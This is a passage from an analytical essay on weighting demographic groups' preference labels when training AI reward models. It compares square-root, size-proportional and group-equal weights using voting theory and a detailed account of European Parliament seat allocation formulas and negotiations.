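The measurements also contradict Kirsch's assumption that groups' opinions are independent. In the safety data, agreement (alpha) between a man and a woman was 0.175, about the same as between two men or two women. Agreement between a region's raters and outsiders was 73 to 100 per cent as strong as agreement within the region. Combining people into blocs makes groups look even more alike, because individual differences average out. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the most popular answers of men and women instead of individuals' answers, alpha rose to 0.800.

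The pattern varies by dataset. White men's most popular answers matched other raters' much less closely, at 0.446. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports low agreement across demographic groups of ordinary raters, but not among experts, on another set of safety judgments.

If groups' opinions are correlated, one group's label carries information about what other groups want, so small groups' labels should get some extra weight. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) analysed leanings that are partly common to all groups. The weights that bring the council closest to a popular vote are then a constant, the same for every group, plus a part proportional to population. In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) found that when people imitate each other weakly, the optimal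 weights are a constant plus a part proportional to the square root of population. When imitation is strong and all groups lean the same way, any weights are optimal.

Correlation between groups can change the weights a lot. Suppose the leanings of groups A to E follow bell curves of equal width, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two groups. The same criterion then gives the five groups 31.7, 24.5, 18.7, 14.2 and 10.9 per cent of the weight, close to the square-root shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. The match is a coincidence of the chosen correlation and the number of groups. A should have 9 times E's weight if the correlation is 0, 4.4 times if it is 0.2, and twice if it is 0.8.

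This gives a developer who has only majority labels an argument for degressive weights, based on measured correlations instead of Penrose's assumption of independence. The argument is weaker for groups that mostly agree. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) shows that under some conditions almost any weights do about equally well. The choice of weights matters most on questions where groups disagree, and those questions have little influence on an average over all prompts. The argument does not hold if the developer combines group means instead of majority labels, because size-proportional weights then reproduce the average of all people whether or not the groups are correlated.

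### Rewards on different scales

If one group's members spread their scores twice as widely as another's for the same strength of feeling, the first group in effect has twice the weight. In the first example, X would lose under size-proportional weights if members of A and B scored only 17 per cent more cautiously than everyone else.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The scores bunched at 1, 50 and 100, and people differed in how much of the scale they used. Kirk and colleagues say such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. They also give a version that subtracts each person's average score and divides by the spread of their scores. This removes differences in how people use the slider, but also any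 real difference in how much they care.

Standardising whole groups causes a different problem. Suppose the developer divides each group's mean rewards by their spread across responses, so that every group's rewards vary equally. With only two responses, this turns each group's mean into +1 or −1, which is a majority label under another name. With more responses, one person's influence becomes

w / (N × spread)

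and equal influence requires w to be proportional to N × spread. If members judge independently, the spread of their mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the fair weight is proportional to √N. So the square-root rule does fit one kind of reward averaging, although the developer creates the need for it by standardising. If members share leanings, the spread hardly shrinks with size and the fair weight is close to proportional to population. In every case, multiplying by N × spread exactly undoes the standardisation, so it is simpler to standardise each person's scores, if at all, and leave the group means alone.

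### More than two responses

Penrose and Kirsch analysed yes-or-no votes, but a chatbot can answer a prompt in many ways. Group mean rewards can be added as before, because each response has its own combined reward and each person's influence on it is still w/N. Kim and colleagues point out that standard reward training ranks responses as the Borda count does, scoring each by how often people prefer it to other responses. A group's Borda score for a response is the average of its members' scores, so size-proportional weights again give the result for the whole population.

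Majority labels can contradict each other. Suppose most people in A rank X above Y above Z, most in B rank Y above Z above X, and most in C, D and E rank Z above X above Y. With size-proportional labels, X beats Y by 65 to 25, Y beats Z by 61 to 29, and Z beats X by 54 to 36. Square-root weights produce the same cycle. A reward model cannot represent this cycle, because it gives each response a single number. If the developer fits one to these labels and each pair appears equally often, X gets the highest reward under size-proportional weights and Z under square-root weights. Kirsch's formula cannot be used to decide which result is right, since it only covers choices between two options.

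A different kind of instability arises after the groups are weighted. Kim and colleagues note that when two responses are nearly tied, a tiny shift in opinion can completely reverse the behaviour of a system trained without a penalty for drifting. This does not restore the case for square-root weights, because the winner takes all in the combined total and not inside each group.

### Few annotators per group

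These calculations use each group's true opinion, but a developer sees only the opinions of the annotators who took part. Majority labels are especially sensitive to who is sampled. In the second example, A leans to Y by 51 to 49, but a sample of 25 people from A has a majority for Y only 54 per cent of the time, and the same is true of B. Under size-proportional weights, Y wins only if both samples have a majority for Y, which happens 29 per cent of the time. X, the response that most people prefer, wins the other 71 per cent of the time, but through sampling luck. With group means and the same 125 annotators, X wins about 96 per cent of the time.

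Individual scores are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated an identical answer to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only gaps of at least 15 points, so it does not measure how often people contradict themselves. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of 21 chatbots became unreliable when they drew 100 participants at random, with the top ten almost interchangeable.

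A statistician would respond to a noisy group estimate by shrinking it towards the average of all groups. The share of the group's own estimate to keep is

keep = V / (V + s² / n)

where V is the variance of true opinion between groups, s² is the variance between people within a group, and n is the number of annotators from the group. Suppose groups' true support for a response typically differs by 10 percentage points, and opinion within each group is nearly evenly split. A group with 9 annotators should keep 26 per cent of its own estimate, one with 25 should keep half, and one with 100 should keep 80 per cent.

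This is a legitimate reason to change a weight, but it depends on the number of annotators, not on population, and it often has the opposite effect to the square root. If a developer recruits 81 annotators from A and 9 from E, in proportion to size, A's own answers should get 26 times the weight of E's, instead of 9 times. Noise justifies giving smaller groups more weight only when larger ones are harder to measure, as in Wu, Chen and colleagues' predictions of national opinion.

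Shrinking improves the average but makes results worse for groups with unusual views, because it replaces part of what their annotators said with what everyone else said. Kirk and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they let samples of Americans choose a chatbot for everyone. Samples of 100 White participants seemed to choose better for the public as a whole than representative samples of 100, but their choices were worse for non-White participants. A developer can limit this harm by shrinking a group towards others with similar opinions, or avoid most of it by recruiting more annotators from small groups and then weighting their answers back to population shares.

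## How seats in the European Parliament are divided

The European Parliament is a large working example of degressive weights, with 720 seats divided among 27 member states. Members sit in party groups drawn from the whole Union, and those from one state don't vote as a block, so a delegation of 21 can split 12 to 9. This makes a delegation more like a group mean reward than a majority label. Penrose's argument therefore can't justify degressive seats, which need a different reason, such as giving small states enough members to represent more than one of their parties. Mathematicians have developed exact formulas for degressive seats, but governments have not adopted any of them.

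### The treaty and the two tests

Article 14(2) of the Treaty on European Union allows Parliament at most 750 members plus its president. Each state must have at least 6 seats and at most 96, and representation must be "degressively proportional". Under any formula, these limits keep seats far from proportional to population. Germany has 160 times as many people as Malta but can have at most 16 times as many seats, so each German member represents about ten times as many people as each Maltese member.

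The treaty does not define "degressively proportional". In 2007 Parliament adopted a definition with two tests:

- A larger state must have at least as many seats as a smaller one.
- Each member from a larger state must represent more people than each member from a smaller one.

Because seats are whole numbers, it can be impossible to pass both tests. Going from 21 seats to 22 is an increase of 4.8 per cent, so a state with 22 seats must have at least 4.8 per cent more people than any state with 21. Czechia, Sweden, Portugal and Greece all have between 10.3 and 10.6 million people, and the largest is only 2.4 per cent bigger than the smallest. All four must therefore have the same number of seats, which is impossible if they have 86 between them. With 22 each for Czechia and Sweden and 21 each for Portugal and Greece, for example, a Swedish member represents 479,000 people and a Portuguese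 member 497,000, although Sweden is larger. In a parliament of fixed size, several such clusters can leave no valid allocation.

In 2013 the European Council, made up of national leaders, adopted a definition that avoids this problem, and it repeated the definition in 2018 and 2023. The second test now compares each state's population with its number of seats before rounding. In one formula Sweden is entitled to 21.1 seats and Portugal to 20.96. Sweden then has 499,700 people per seat and Portugal 498,000, so the formula passes, even though Sweden has fewer people per seat than Portugal once their seats are rounded up to 22 and 21.

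A developer who weights group rewards avoids this rounding problem, because a weight can be any fraction. Rounding matters only if the developer allocates whole places, for example on a panel of raters.

The 2013 definition leaves an infinite number of options for the formula, as Collado Jiménez and Nienaß (2024) note in *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament*, a draft report for Parliament's constitutional affairs committee.

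### The Cambridge Compromise

In January 2011 the committee convened a meeting of academics in Cambridge to recommend a formula. The participants, who included Życzkowski and Słomczyński, the originators of the Jagiellonian Compromise, unanimously proposed this procedure:

1. Give every state five base seats.
2. Divide each state's population by a common divisor and add the result to the five.
3. Round up to a whole number, and reduce any number above 96 to 96.
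4. If the total is too high, raise the divisor and repeat. If it is too low, reduce the divisor and repeat.

Rounding up guarantees the minimum of six seats, since even the smallest state has a fraction of a seat to add to its five.

Suppose groups A to E share 49 seats. A divisor of 5 million gives 45 seats, and 3.5 million gives 54. Any divisor from 4 million to just under 4.17 million gives 49, and the table uses 4.1 million.

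| Group | Population (millions) | Seats before rounding | Seats | Millions of people per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 5 + 8.78 | 14 | 2.57 |
| B | 25 | 5 + 6.10 | 12 | 2.08 |
| C | 16 | 5 + 3.90 | 9 | 1.78 |
| D | 9 | 5 + 2.20 | 8 | 1.13 |
| E | 4 | 5 + 0.98 | 6 | 0.67 |

Before rounding, the formula always passes the second test unless the cap applies. If a state has population p and the divisor is d, the number of people per seat is

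p / (5 + p/d) = 1 / (5/p + 1/d)

As p grows, 5/p shrinks, so people per seat rises towards d but never reaches it.

Without rounding and the cap, the formula produces blended weights, a single set that averages group-equal and size-proportional weighting. The base seats are the equal part. In the five-group example they make up a little over half of the total before rounding, and a person in E has 3.9 times the weight of a person in A, more than under the square-root rule. In the real Parliament, the 135 base seats make up a little under a fifth of the total.

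Like group-equal weights, base seats reward a group for splitting. If A split into two halves of 18 million people each, the formula would give each half 9 seats out of 49, or 18 together instead of 14. This matters little in the Parliament because member states rarely divide, but a developer can redraw stakeholder groups at will.

Pukelsheim and Grimmett applied the Cambridge Compromise to the populations that the Council used for its votes in 2023. The divisor for 720 seats is 754,000. Germany would receive 115.3 seats before rounding, so the cap reduces it to 96. France would rise from 81 to 95, only one fewer than Germany, which has 15 million more people. Hungary and Austria would each lose three seats, and 33 seats in all would move from one country to another.

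Collado Jiménez and Nienaß report complaints that the formula neglects medium-sized states and does not always respect degressivity. Reformers had hoped to compensate those states by changing the voting rules in the Council, where governments vote. That would have required changing the treaty, and nobody pursued it.

### The Power Compromise

Pukelsheim and Grimmett changed two things to produce their Power Compromise. Each state starts with four base seats instead of five, and the formula raises its population to an exponent before dividing:

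seats = 4 + populationᵅ / divisor, rounded up

They find the exponent by trial:

1. Choose an exponent and raise every population to it.
2. Find the divisor that brings the total to 720 after rounding up.
3. Check Germany's number of seats. A higher exponent gives Germany more seats, and a lower one gives it fewer.
4. Keep the smallest exponent that still gives Germany 96.

Exponents from 0.8095 to 0.81746 all pass the third step. Germany's seats before rounding range from 95.04 at the lowest exponent to 95.9995 at the highest, which round up to 96. Pukelsheim and Grimmett choose 0.8095 because the smallest exponent makes the allocation most degressive, and the divisor is then 28,321.

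The same method could limit A to 13 seats in the five-group example. With five base seats, populations in millions, an exponent of 0.8 and a divisor of 2.2, groups A to E receive 13, 11, 10, 8 and 7 seats. A and B each get one seat fewer than under the Cambridge Compromise, and C and E each get one more.

The exponent of 0.8095 therefore follows from the cap of 96, the size of Parliament and the populations of the current members. It doesn't measure how much small states deserve or how much people within a state agree. Pukelsheim and Grimmett calculate that if the United Kingdom rejoined and Ukraine joined, no state would reach 96 seats. The cap would then have no effect, and the exponent would become 1. A developer who used 0.8095 to weight group rewards would be adopting a result of a seat limit that has no counterpart in training.

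The exponent also makes the formula harder to explain. It turns Germany's 83.2 million people into 2.58 million "adjusted units", or 3 per cent of the original figure, and Malta's 521,000 into 42,000 units, or 8 per cent. Pukelsheim and Grimmett admit that these units have no reasonable interpretation. The advantage of the Power Compromise is that it would move only seven seats from the allocation governments have already accepted.

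### The present allocation

The European Council fixed the seat allocation for 2024 to 2029 on 22 September 2023, as Agence Europe's *Composition of European Parliament for 2024-2029 term ratified* reported. The table compares it with the allocations the two formulas give for the 2023 populations.

| State | Population (millions) | Seats now | People per seat now | Cambridge Compromise | Power Compromise |
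|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.2 | 96 | 867,000 | 96 | 96 |
| France | 67.8 | 81 | 838,000 | 95 | 82 |
| Poland | 37.7 | 53 | 710,000 | 55 | 52 |
| Portugal | 10.4 | 21 | 497,000 | 19 | 21 |
| Malta | 0.5 | 6 | 87,000 | 6 | 6 |

Malta has 5.7 times as many seats per person as Portugal and ten times as many as Germany. No single power of population fits the seat counts of all the states. Between Portugal and Germany, seats grow roughly as population to the power 0.73, but between Malta and Portugal the power is only 0.42. The minimum of six seats gives the smallest states far more seats than the curve that fits the larger ones would.

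On these population figures the present allocation passes both tests even after rounding. It failed the second test soon afterwards, because populations changed. The political scientist Müller (2024), in *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, used slightly later figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which show four breaches:

| Larger state | People per seat | Smaller state | People per seat |
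|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 785,000 | Spain | 788,000 |
| Romania | 577,000 | Netherlands | 579,000 |
| Bulgaria | 382,000 | Denmark | 395,000 |
| Slovakia | 364,000 | Ireland | 371,000 |

These breaches are small and don't make the allocation unlawful, because the 2013 definition applies before rounding. The definition constrains seats calculated by a formula, but it only very weakly constrains negotiated seats, which have no values before rounding. Italy's 76 seats could have been rounded from 75.5, which would mean 791,000 people per seat and satisfy the test against Spain, or from some other number. Pukelsheim and Grimmett point out that the European Council's decisions don't include population figures, so nobody can check from the decisions alone whether the allocation is degressive.

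The result also depends on whom the statisticians count. They count residents, including people from outside the EU and stateless people. Pukelsheim and Grimmett call the question delicate and recommend the same population figures that the Council uses. A developer who weights countries by population would similarly have to choose whether to count residents, users of the system or everyone it affects, and that choice could change the weights more than a small change in the exponent.

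### Proportional completion

Degressive seats also distort the balance between parties. A European party that is strong in small states wins more seats than its share of the vote justifies. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected in 2009 that a majority of members might therefore not represent a majority of voters.

Müller's proposal leaves the states' seats unequal and corrects the party totals with extra seats, which voters would fill through EU-wide party lists:

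1. Voters elect each state's members as they do now, and these members keep their seats.
2. Subtract the seats of parties that belong to no European party, and divide the rest of Parliament among the European parties in proportion to their EU-wide votes. The result is each party's entitlement.
3. Subtract the seats that each party has already won in the states, and fill the difference from its EU-wide list.
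4. If a party has already won more than its entitlement, it keeps those seats and receives no more, and the other parties' entitlements shrink.

Austria and Scotland already elect their parliaments by similar methods. In Müller's example, a parliament has 180 state seats and 20 EU-wide seats.

| Party | Share of EU-wide vote | State seats | Entitlement | EU-wide seats added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
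| A | 35% | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| B | 33% | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| C | 17% | 26 | 31 | 5 |
| D | 15% | 23 | 28 | 5 |
| Unaffiliated | – | 15 | – | – |

In the example, party B wins more state seats than party A despite getting fewer votes, and the EU-wide seats put A ahead. In 2022 Parliament proposed 28 EU-wide seats, but it wanted to divide them by vote share without regard to the state results. In the example, that method would still leave B ahead by 67 seats to 63.

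The correction works only if there are enough EU-wide seats. If the example had only 7, B would keep 60 seats, though entitled to 57, and still finish one seat ahead of A. Müller estimates from the 2014 and 2019 election results that between a tenth and a seventh of all seats should be EU-wide, and suggests 75 to 100 in a parliament of 751.

Müller expects that large states would accept even more degressive seats once their voters no longer lose influence over the party balance. He therefore pairs the correction with a rule that gives states seats in proportion to the square root of their population, with a minimum of six. With 75 EU-wide seats, Germany would fall from 96 to 68, France from 81 to 61 and Portugal from 21 to 20, while Malta would keep 6. Müller recommends the square root because it is simple and helps small and medium-sized states, not because of Penrose's reasoning about decisive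 votes. After rounding, even this rule fails the strict test, because each Danish member would represent 328,997 people and each member from Finland, which is smaller, would represent 329,004.

Proportional completion resembles the survey practice of over-sampling small provinces and then weighting their answers to match their share of the population. A developer can apply this method to reward models more easily than the EU can apply it to elections, because reweighting doesn't depend on a limited number of extra seats. Müller's version gives equal weight to votes cast rather than to residents, so a state where few residents vote has less influence on the party totals than its population would suggest.

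### Why governments still bargain over seats

Under Article 14(2), Parliament proposes an allocation, the European Council must approve it unanimously, and Parliament must then consent. Any formula that takes seats from a state gives that state's government a reason to use its veto. The Power Compromise would move only seven seats, but Italy, Poland, Romania, Hungary, Austria and Lithuania would each lose at least one. Collado Jiménez and Nienaß write that every state tries to minimise its losses and maximise its gains.

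Governments have accepted losing seats when the treaty left them no alternative. Croatia's accession in 2013 temporarily raised Parliament to 766 members, above the treaty limit of 751, so 15 seats had to be cut before the 2014 election. Germany lost three and twelve other states lost one each. No state gained any (Subotić and Dimitrov, 2026, *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament*).

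Britain's departure in 2020 freed 73 seats, which made bargaining easier. Governments shared out 27 of them and kept 46 in reserve, leaving Parliament with 705 members. Before the 2024 election they shared out 15 more, and no state lost a seat either time.

A formula played little part in the negotiations over those 15 seats. Parliament first proposed 11 extra seats for nine states that had too few members for their size. Agence Europe's *European Parliament recommends a 716 seat chamber for 2024 2029 legislature* reported that the plan kept over-represented states' seats unchanged, and that members rejected amendments to give Belgium a 22nd seat and France 83. The European Council then added four seats: one for Belgium, one for Poland and two for France. Loránt Vincze, one of the two members in charge of Parliament's proposal, complained in a statement published by IEU Monitoring that the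 leaders had added them without consulting Parliament.

Governments can use spare seats to correct some under-representation without a dispute, but only 31 remain below the limit. Reward weights have no such reserve because they always add up to a fixed total. If a developer raises one group's share, the other groups' combined share has to fall by the same amount.

### The 2026 deadline

In Decision (EU) 2023/2061, which set the present number of seats per country, the European Council asked Parliament to propose an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" allocation method by the end of 2026. A separate proposal for the seat numbers from 2029 is due by the end of 2027, if possible.

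Collado Jiménez and Nienaß produced their draft in January 2024. They wanted a formula that citizens could understand, combining base seats, seats proportional to population and seats proportional to its square root. They also wanted Parliament to refuse its consent if the European Council departed from the formula. The draft did not include the calculation and had only the word "placeholder" in its place.

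Members then proposed 134 amendments, published in February (European Parliament, 2024), and some challenged the whole project. Antonio Maria Rinaldi argued that the method should not be a permanent mathematical calculation and should reflect what each state pays into the EU budget. Paulo Rangel wanted Parliament to consider seats together with voting in the Council, where population already counts. Charles Goerens and three colleagues proposed replacing a call for agreement on a method with a call to reopen discussions.

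The committee did not settle the matter before the June 2024 elections. Parltrack's record of the file, *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament*, listed it as awaiting a committee decision. In October the new committee gave the report to the centre-right European People's Party group, according to minutes from the European Parliament (2024). The committee's chair, Sven Simon, told the news site EUobserver that there was still no clear mathematical formula and that changing the system would probably cause "significant debate" (*AFCO*, 2024).

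In January 2026, Subotić and Dimitrov still described seat allocation as a matter for political bargaining, with no binding formula. The committee's recorded votes on 24 February and 18 March 2026, listed on the European Parliament's *Votes* page, were on other subjects. Even if Parliament proposed a method on time, every government would have to agree to it before it could bind them.

### What enlargement would change

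New members would make the bargaining harder, because Parliament has a maximum size and every new state needs at least six seats. Müller describes three ways to make room: raise the limit of 751, reduce the minimum of six, or take more seats from the larger states. He rejects the first because Parliament is already one of the largest in the world, and the second because small states would have too few seats to represent their main parties. The third would make the allocation more degressive. Under the Cambridge Compromise, the largest state would have 10 times as many people per seat as the smallest with 35 members, and 18 times as many with 40, including Türkiye and Iceland, up from 9.7 times now.

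Subotić and Dimitrov considered a smaller enlargement, in which Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Albania, North Macedonia, Kosovo and Montenegro join. Based on the seats held by current members of similar size, the six countries would receive 62 seats, from 17 for Serbia to 6 for Montenegro. Parliament would then have 782 members, 31 above the limit. If only Albania and Montenegro joined, their 17 seats would fit within the reserve.

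Accession treaties can suspend the limit on Parliament's size until the next election. Parliament grew to 785 members when Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007, although the limit was then 732. From 2029, however, members from all six Western Balkan states would have to fit within the 751-seat limit unless governments changed the treaty. In 2022, 13 governments said they opposed hasty treaty change.

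Subotić and Dimitrov simulated a seat allocation that governments might agree on. The six new states would have 59 seats, and existing members would lose 28. France, Italy, Spain and Poland would lose three each, and Germany, Romania and the Netherlands two each. Many of the smallest states would lose none. The simulation is based on political expectations instead of a formula, and it fails the first test of degressivity because Sweden would fall to 20 seats while Hungary, which has about 900,000 fewer people, would keep 21.

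## Reasons for over-representing small groups

European governments disagree about seat numbers, but the treaty commits them all to giving small states more seats per person. Since Penrose's argument doesn't apply to the Parliament, defenders of this rule point to the variety of opinion inside small countries, the equality of states, the declining value of winning each additional vote, and the need to persuade small states to join. A developer who wants to give small stakeholder groups extra weight could use any of these reasons that also applies to people who rate chatbot answers.

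### Room for a country's different opinions

In strict proportion to population, Malta would have less than one of the European Parliament's 720 seats, and even one member can't speak for both a country's government and its opposition. In a 2007 resolution that Müller quotes, the Parliament said that the main strands of opinion in each state should have members, which it called the principle of plurality. Müller adds that public debate in Europe still takes place mostly within each country. Members carry arguments between that debate and the Parliament, and they can do so for the whole country only if its main parties have seats.

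Giving small countries extra seats protects variety between countries better than variety within them. A view held by 5 per cent of Germans has about 4.2 million supporters, eight times the population of Malta. Their proportional share of Germany's 96 seats would be about five, one fewer than Malta has, and they aren't guaranteed even those.

For annotators, the number that a group needs follows from a short calculation. If a share s of the group holds some view, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen annotators holds it is

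1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A developer needs at least 9 annotators from a group to have a 95 per cent chance of including a view that 30 per cent of the group holds. A view held by 10 per cent requires 29, and one held by 5 per cent requires 59. These minimums do not depend on the group's population, so they are the same for group A, with 36 million people, as for group E, with 4 million.

A parliament can't add Maltese members without also giving Malta more votes, because every member has one vote. An AI developer can recruit more annotators from a small group without giving the group more weight. If 300 annotators come from groups A to E in proportion to size, 13 are from E, and the chance that at least one of them holds a view shared by 10 per cent of E is 75 per cent. Recruiting 16 more from E raises the chance to 95 per cent, and reweighting the answers, as survey statisticians do, keeps E's share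 of the weight at 4.4 per cent. The aim of hearing a group's range of views therefore supports a minimum number of annotators from each group, but not an increase in the group's weight.

Even the minimum achieves less in training than in a parliament, because members of a parliament can speak, ask questions and change each other's minds, while an annotator's score is only averaged with the others. A view that 10 per cent of E holds has 0.4 per cent of the total weight, whether one annotator expresses it or three do. Recruiting those annotators has a visible effect only if the developer also uses their judgments in another way, such as reporting results for each group separately or training on prompts that the group's members wrote.

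### Equality between states

Another defence treats the European Union as a union of citizens and of states. Equality between citizens would give each state seats in proportion to its population, while equality between states would give each the same number. Degressive seats fall between the two. Müller names the philosopher Jürgen Habermas as a source of this appeal to state equality.

Taken literally, the argument leads to a blend of size-proportional and group-equal weights. If each counts for half, groups A to E get 30, 23.9, 18.9, 15 and 12.2 per cent, which is close to the square-root shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. But the argument does not fix the mixture at one half. If group-equal weights count for a quarter, A gets 35 per cent and E gets 8.3.

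The treaty's wording counts against this defence. It describes the Parliament as "composed of representatives of the Union's citizens" (quoted in Cegiełka 2011, *Degressive Proportionality in the European Parliament*), and states have their own place in the Council. Müller also reports von Achenbach's objection that members organise their work in transnational party groups and that national interests play little part in their debates. More generally, a state consists of its citizens, so extra seats for Malta as a state give Maltese people extra influence at everyone else's expense.

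This reason applies only to groups that are members in their own right, able to make decisions, enter agreements and hold a claim that is more than the sum of their people's claims. "People under 30" is a statistical category, and nobody can enter an agreement on its behalf. A few groups do qualify. If the provinces of a federation jointly commission a chatbot for public services, each province is a party to the project. A self-governing indigenous nation could also have such a claim. Most annotators, however, judge as individuals. A Portuguese annotator has no mandate from Portugal, so von Achenbach's objection is even stronger here.

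### The declining value of winning

Suppose a union has one group of 5 million people and four groups of 1 million. Members of each group always agree with each other, and each group is equally likely to want yes or no on any question, independently of the others. If votes are proportional to population, the large group always gets its way, and each small group gets its way only half the time, when it happens to agree with the large group.

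If the large group instead has only three times the votes of a small one, it loses when all four small groups oppose it, which happens on one question in 16. Its members then get their way 93.75 per cent of the time, and members of the small groups 56.25 per cent. The average number of people satisfied on a question falls from 7 million to 6.94 million. But if the value of getting one's way grows with the square root of how often it happens, an extra success means more to people who rarely win, and total value rises slightly, from 7.83 million to 7.84 million.

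Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Apportionment*, build a general theory from an example of this kind. Each person's satisfaction with a voting system is ψ(π), where π is how often decisions match that person's wishes, and ψ is a function that rises more slowly as π increases. The best system maximises the sum of ψ(π) over all people. They prove that it is a weighted vote in which a proposal needs more than half of the total weight, and in which

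group weight ∝ N × ψ′(π)

Here N is the group's population and ψ′(π) is the value to one member of a small increase in π. In the best system, members of larger groups get their way at least as often as members of smaller ones, so ψ′ is no higher for them and their weight per person is no larger, which makes the weights degressive. If ψ is a straight line, the weights are proportional to population. If only the least successful person matters, all groups get equal weight.

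Unlike Penrose's argument, this one does not require people to vote independently within their group, and it gives no particular reason to use an exponent of one half. The table gives the best weights for groups A to E if ψ is the logarithm, which makes the weight proportional to N/π. In the "united" columns all members of a group agree, and in the "divided" columns each member shares the group's general opinion 60 per cent of the time.

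| Group | Share of population | How often members get their way, united | Best weight, united | How often members get their way, divided | Best weight, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 81.3% | 34.9% | 56.3% | 38.6% |
| B | 27.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 53.8% | 28.1% |
| C | 17.8% | 68.8% | 18.3% | 53.8% | 18.0% |
| D | 10% | 56.3% | 12.6% | 51.3% | 10.6% |
| E | 4.4% | 56.3% | 5.6% | 51.3% | 4.7% |

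If groups are united, a person in E gets 1.44 times the weight of a person in A, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.83. If groups are divided, the ratio is 1.10 and the exponent is 0.96. The square-root rule would give a ratio of 3. Divided groups need little correction because the winning side always includes many people from the losing groups, so everyone's success rate is close to one half. The annotators whose agreement Prabhakaran and colleagues measured fall between the two cases, nearer the divided one.

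The theory requires ψ to be concave, meaning that each increase in a person's chance of success matters less than the one before. Koriyama and colleagues derive this from an example in which a person faces a series of decisions and gains a dollar from each one that goes their way. If each extra dollar matters less, so does each further increase in the chance of success. With two decisions and money valued at its square root, for example, ψ(π) is 2π − 0.59π². But some decisions are worth more together. Koriyama and colleagues mention military sanctions that work only if governments repeat them several times, so a supporter who wins once gains nothing. They suggest treating such linked decisions as one.

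They also offer a different reading, in which the bend reflects the constitution-maker's dislike of inequality. Laslier (2012), in *Why not proportional?*, reviewed the arguments for proportional and degressive representation and called both readings the utilitarian-egalitarian argument. The two readings need different support, because declining value is a claim about people's lives that evidence could refute, while aversion to inequality is a moral position.

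One way to learn which weights people want is to let them choose before they know which group they will belong to. Someone equally likely to be any of the 90 million people should favour the system with the highest sum of ψ(π), and someone who cares more about avoiding a low success rate should favour more degressive weights. In 2014, Matthias Weber ran a laboratory experiment on how people choose voting systems behind such a veil of ignorance. The weights that governments negotiate are poor evidence of what people want, because each government knows which country it represents. A developer would also need an experiment that averages scores instead of counting votes, since the same weights can produce different winners under the two methods.

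### Counting the same reason twice

The link between a group's size and its success is weaker in AI training than in the theory, which assumes that groups' opinions are independent. A small group that usually agrees with a large one gets its way almost as often. Koriyama and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between countries undermines their result. If several countries always agree, they count as one large country in the theory, and their individual weights need not be degressive. Annotators from different groups often agree nearly as much as annotators from the same group, so a group's size poorly predicts how often it loses.

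The theorem covers parliaments as well as councils, but only because every group in the model splits in the same proportion on every question. A group's average then contains no more information than its majority label. Real group averages vary from one comparison to the next, so the theorem does not give the best weights for adding them.

Constitution-makers have to guess from population who will lose most often. A developer can measure how well a trained system serves each group and aim directly at the groups it serves badly. The power mean that Zhong and colleagues use does this when its power k is below 1. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, use a version with separate population weights to choose one set of survey questions or measurements that must serve several populations. They calculate how much a small improvement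 for each population raises the total. If group weights follow the exponent α and v is the value each group gets, their formula implies

pull of a person in E ÷ pull of a person in A = 9¹⁻ᵅ × (v_A / v_E)¹⁻ᵏ

The factor on the left favours E merely for being small, even though the factor on the right already favours E if the system serves it worse. Suppose E gets half the value that A gets and the developer uses the geometric mean, for which k = 0. A person in E then has twice the pull of a person in A under size-proportional weights, and six times the pull under square-root weights. If the developer chose the square root because small groups lose too often, it has counted that disadvantage twice. If E does as well as A, the square root still gives each member of E three times the pull of a member of A, with no disadvantage to correct.

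Lyu and colleagues give every population equal weight in their experiments unless they state otherwise. In the same example, equal weights make the ratio for E and A 18. A pure worst-off rule, such as the one in *MaxMin-RLHF*, uses no group weights, so nothing is counted twice.

### An older route to the square root

Koriyama and colleagues also recount an argument by the economist Henri Theil that leads to an exponent of exactly one half without any assumption about how people vote. Theil imagined a citizen who keeps asking parliament for something. Each attempt finds a willing listener with probability w, the weight of the citizen's country, so the citizen needs 1/w attempts on average. The average over all citizens is lowest when weights are proportional to the square root of population. For groups A to E, it is 4.4 attempts with square-root weights and 5 with either size-proportional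 or group-equal weights.

The square root follows from assuming that a country's citizens don't compete for its members' attention. A person in country A then has the same chance of getting a member's attention as if A were a village with the same number of seats. If N citizens instead share the members' time, so that each person's chance is w/N, the same calculation gives weights proportional to size. Adding group means works in this second way.

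### Who could refuse to take part

The Parliament's 2007 resolution also invoked solidarity, under which "the more populous States agree to be under-represented" so that smaller ones can have a better voice. This agreement is a bargain. A small state can stay out of a union, and it would have almost no say over the union's binding laws in a purely proportional parliament. The large states benefit from its membership, so they offer it extra seats, even if nobody believes those seats are fair in themselves.

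A state's bargaining power depends on how much the other states want it to join and how well it can do alone. Its population matters only indirectly. A rich small state with good alternatives can hold out for more than a poor state of the same size. Bargaining therefore explains why small members often get extra seats, but it does not show that they should.

Consent also means less when people have a lot to lose by refusing. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey make this point about firms, where workers may accept a bad job because they are poor and find it expensive to leave. They see the option of leaving mainly as a way to strengthen a person's voice. They suggest that easier divorce may have improved couples' joint decisions by letting wives negotiate from a stronger position.

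An individual annotator can refuse to work on a training project, but the developer will usually hire someone else. A group has bargaining power only if it controls something the developer can't easily replace, such as fluency in a small language or specialist medical knowledge. A government can bar the finished system from its market, whether or not its citizens contributed judgments. Most people a system affects have no such power, including those who never use it but whose job applications it screens.

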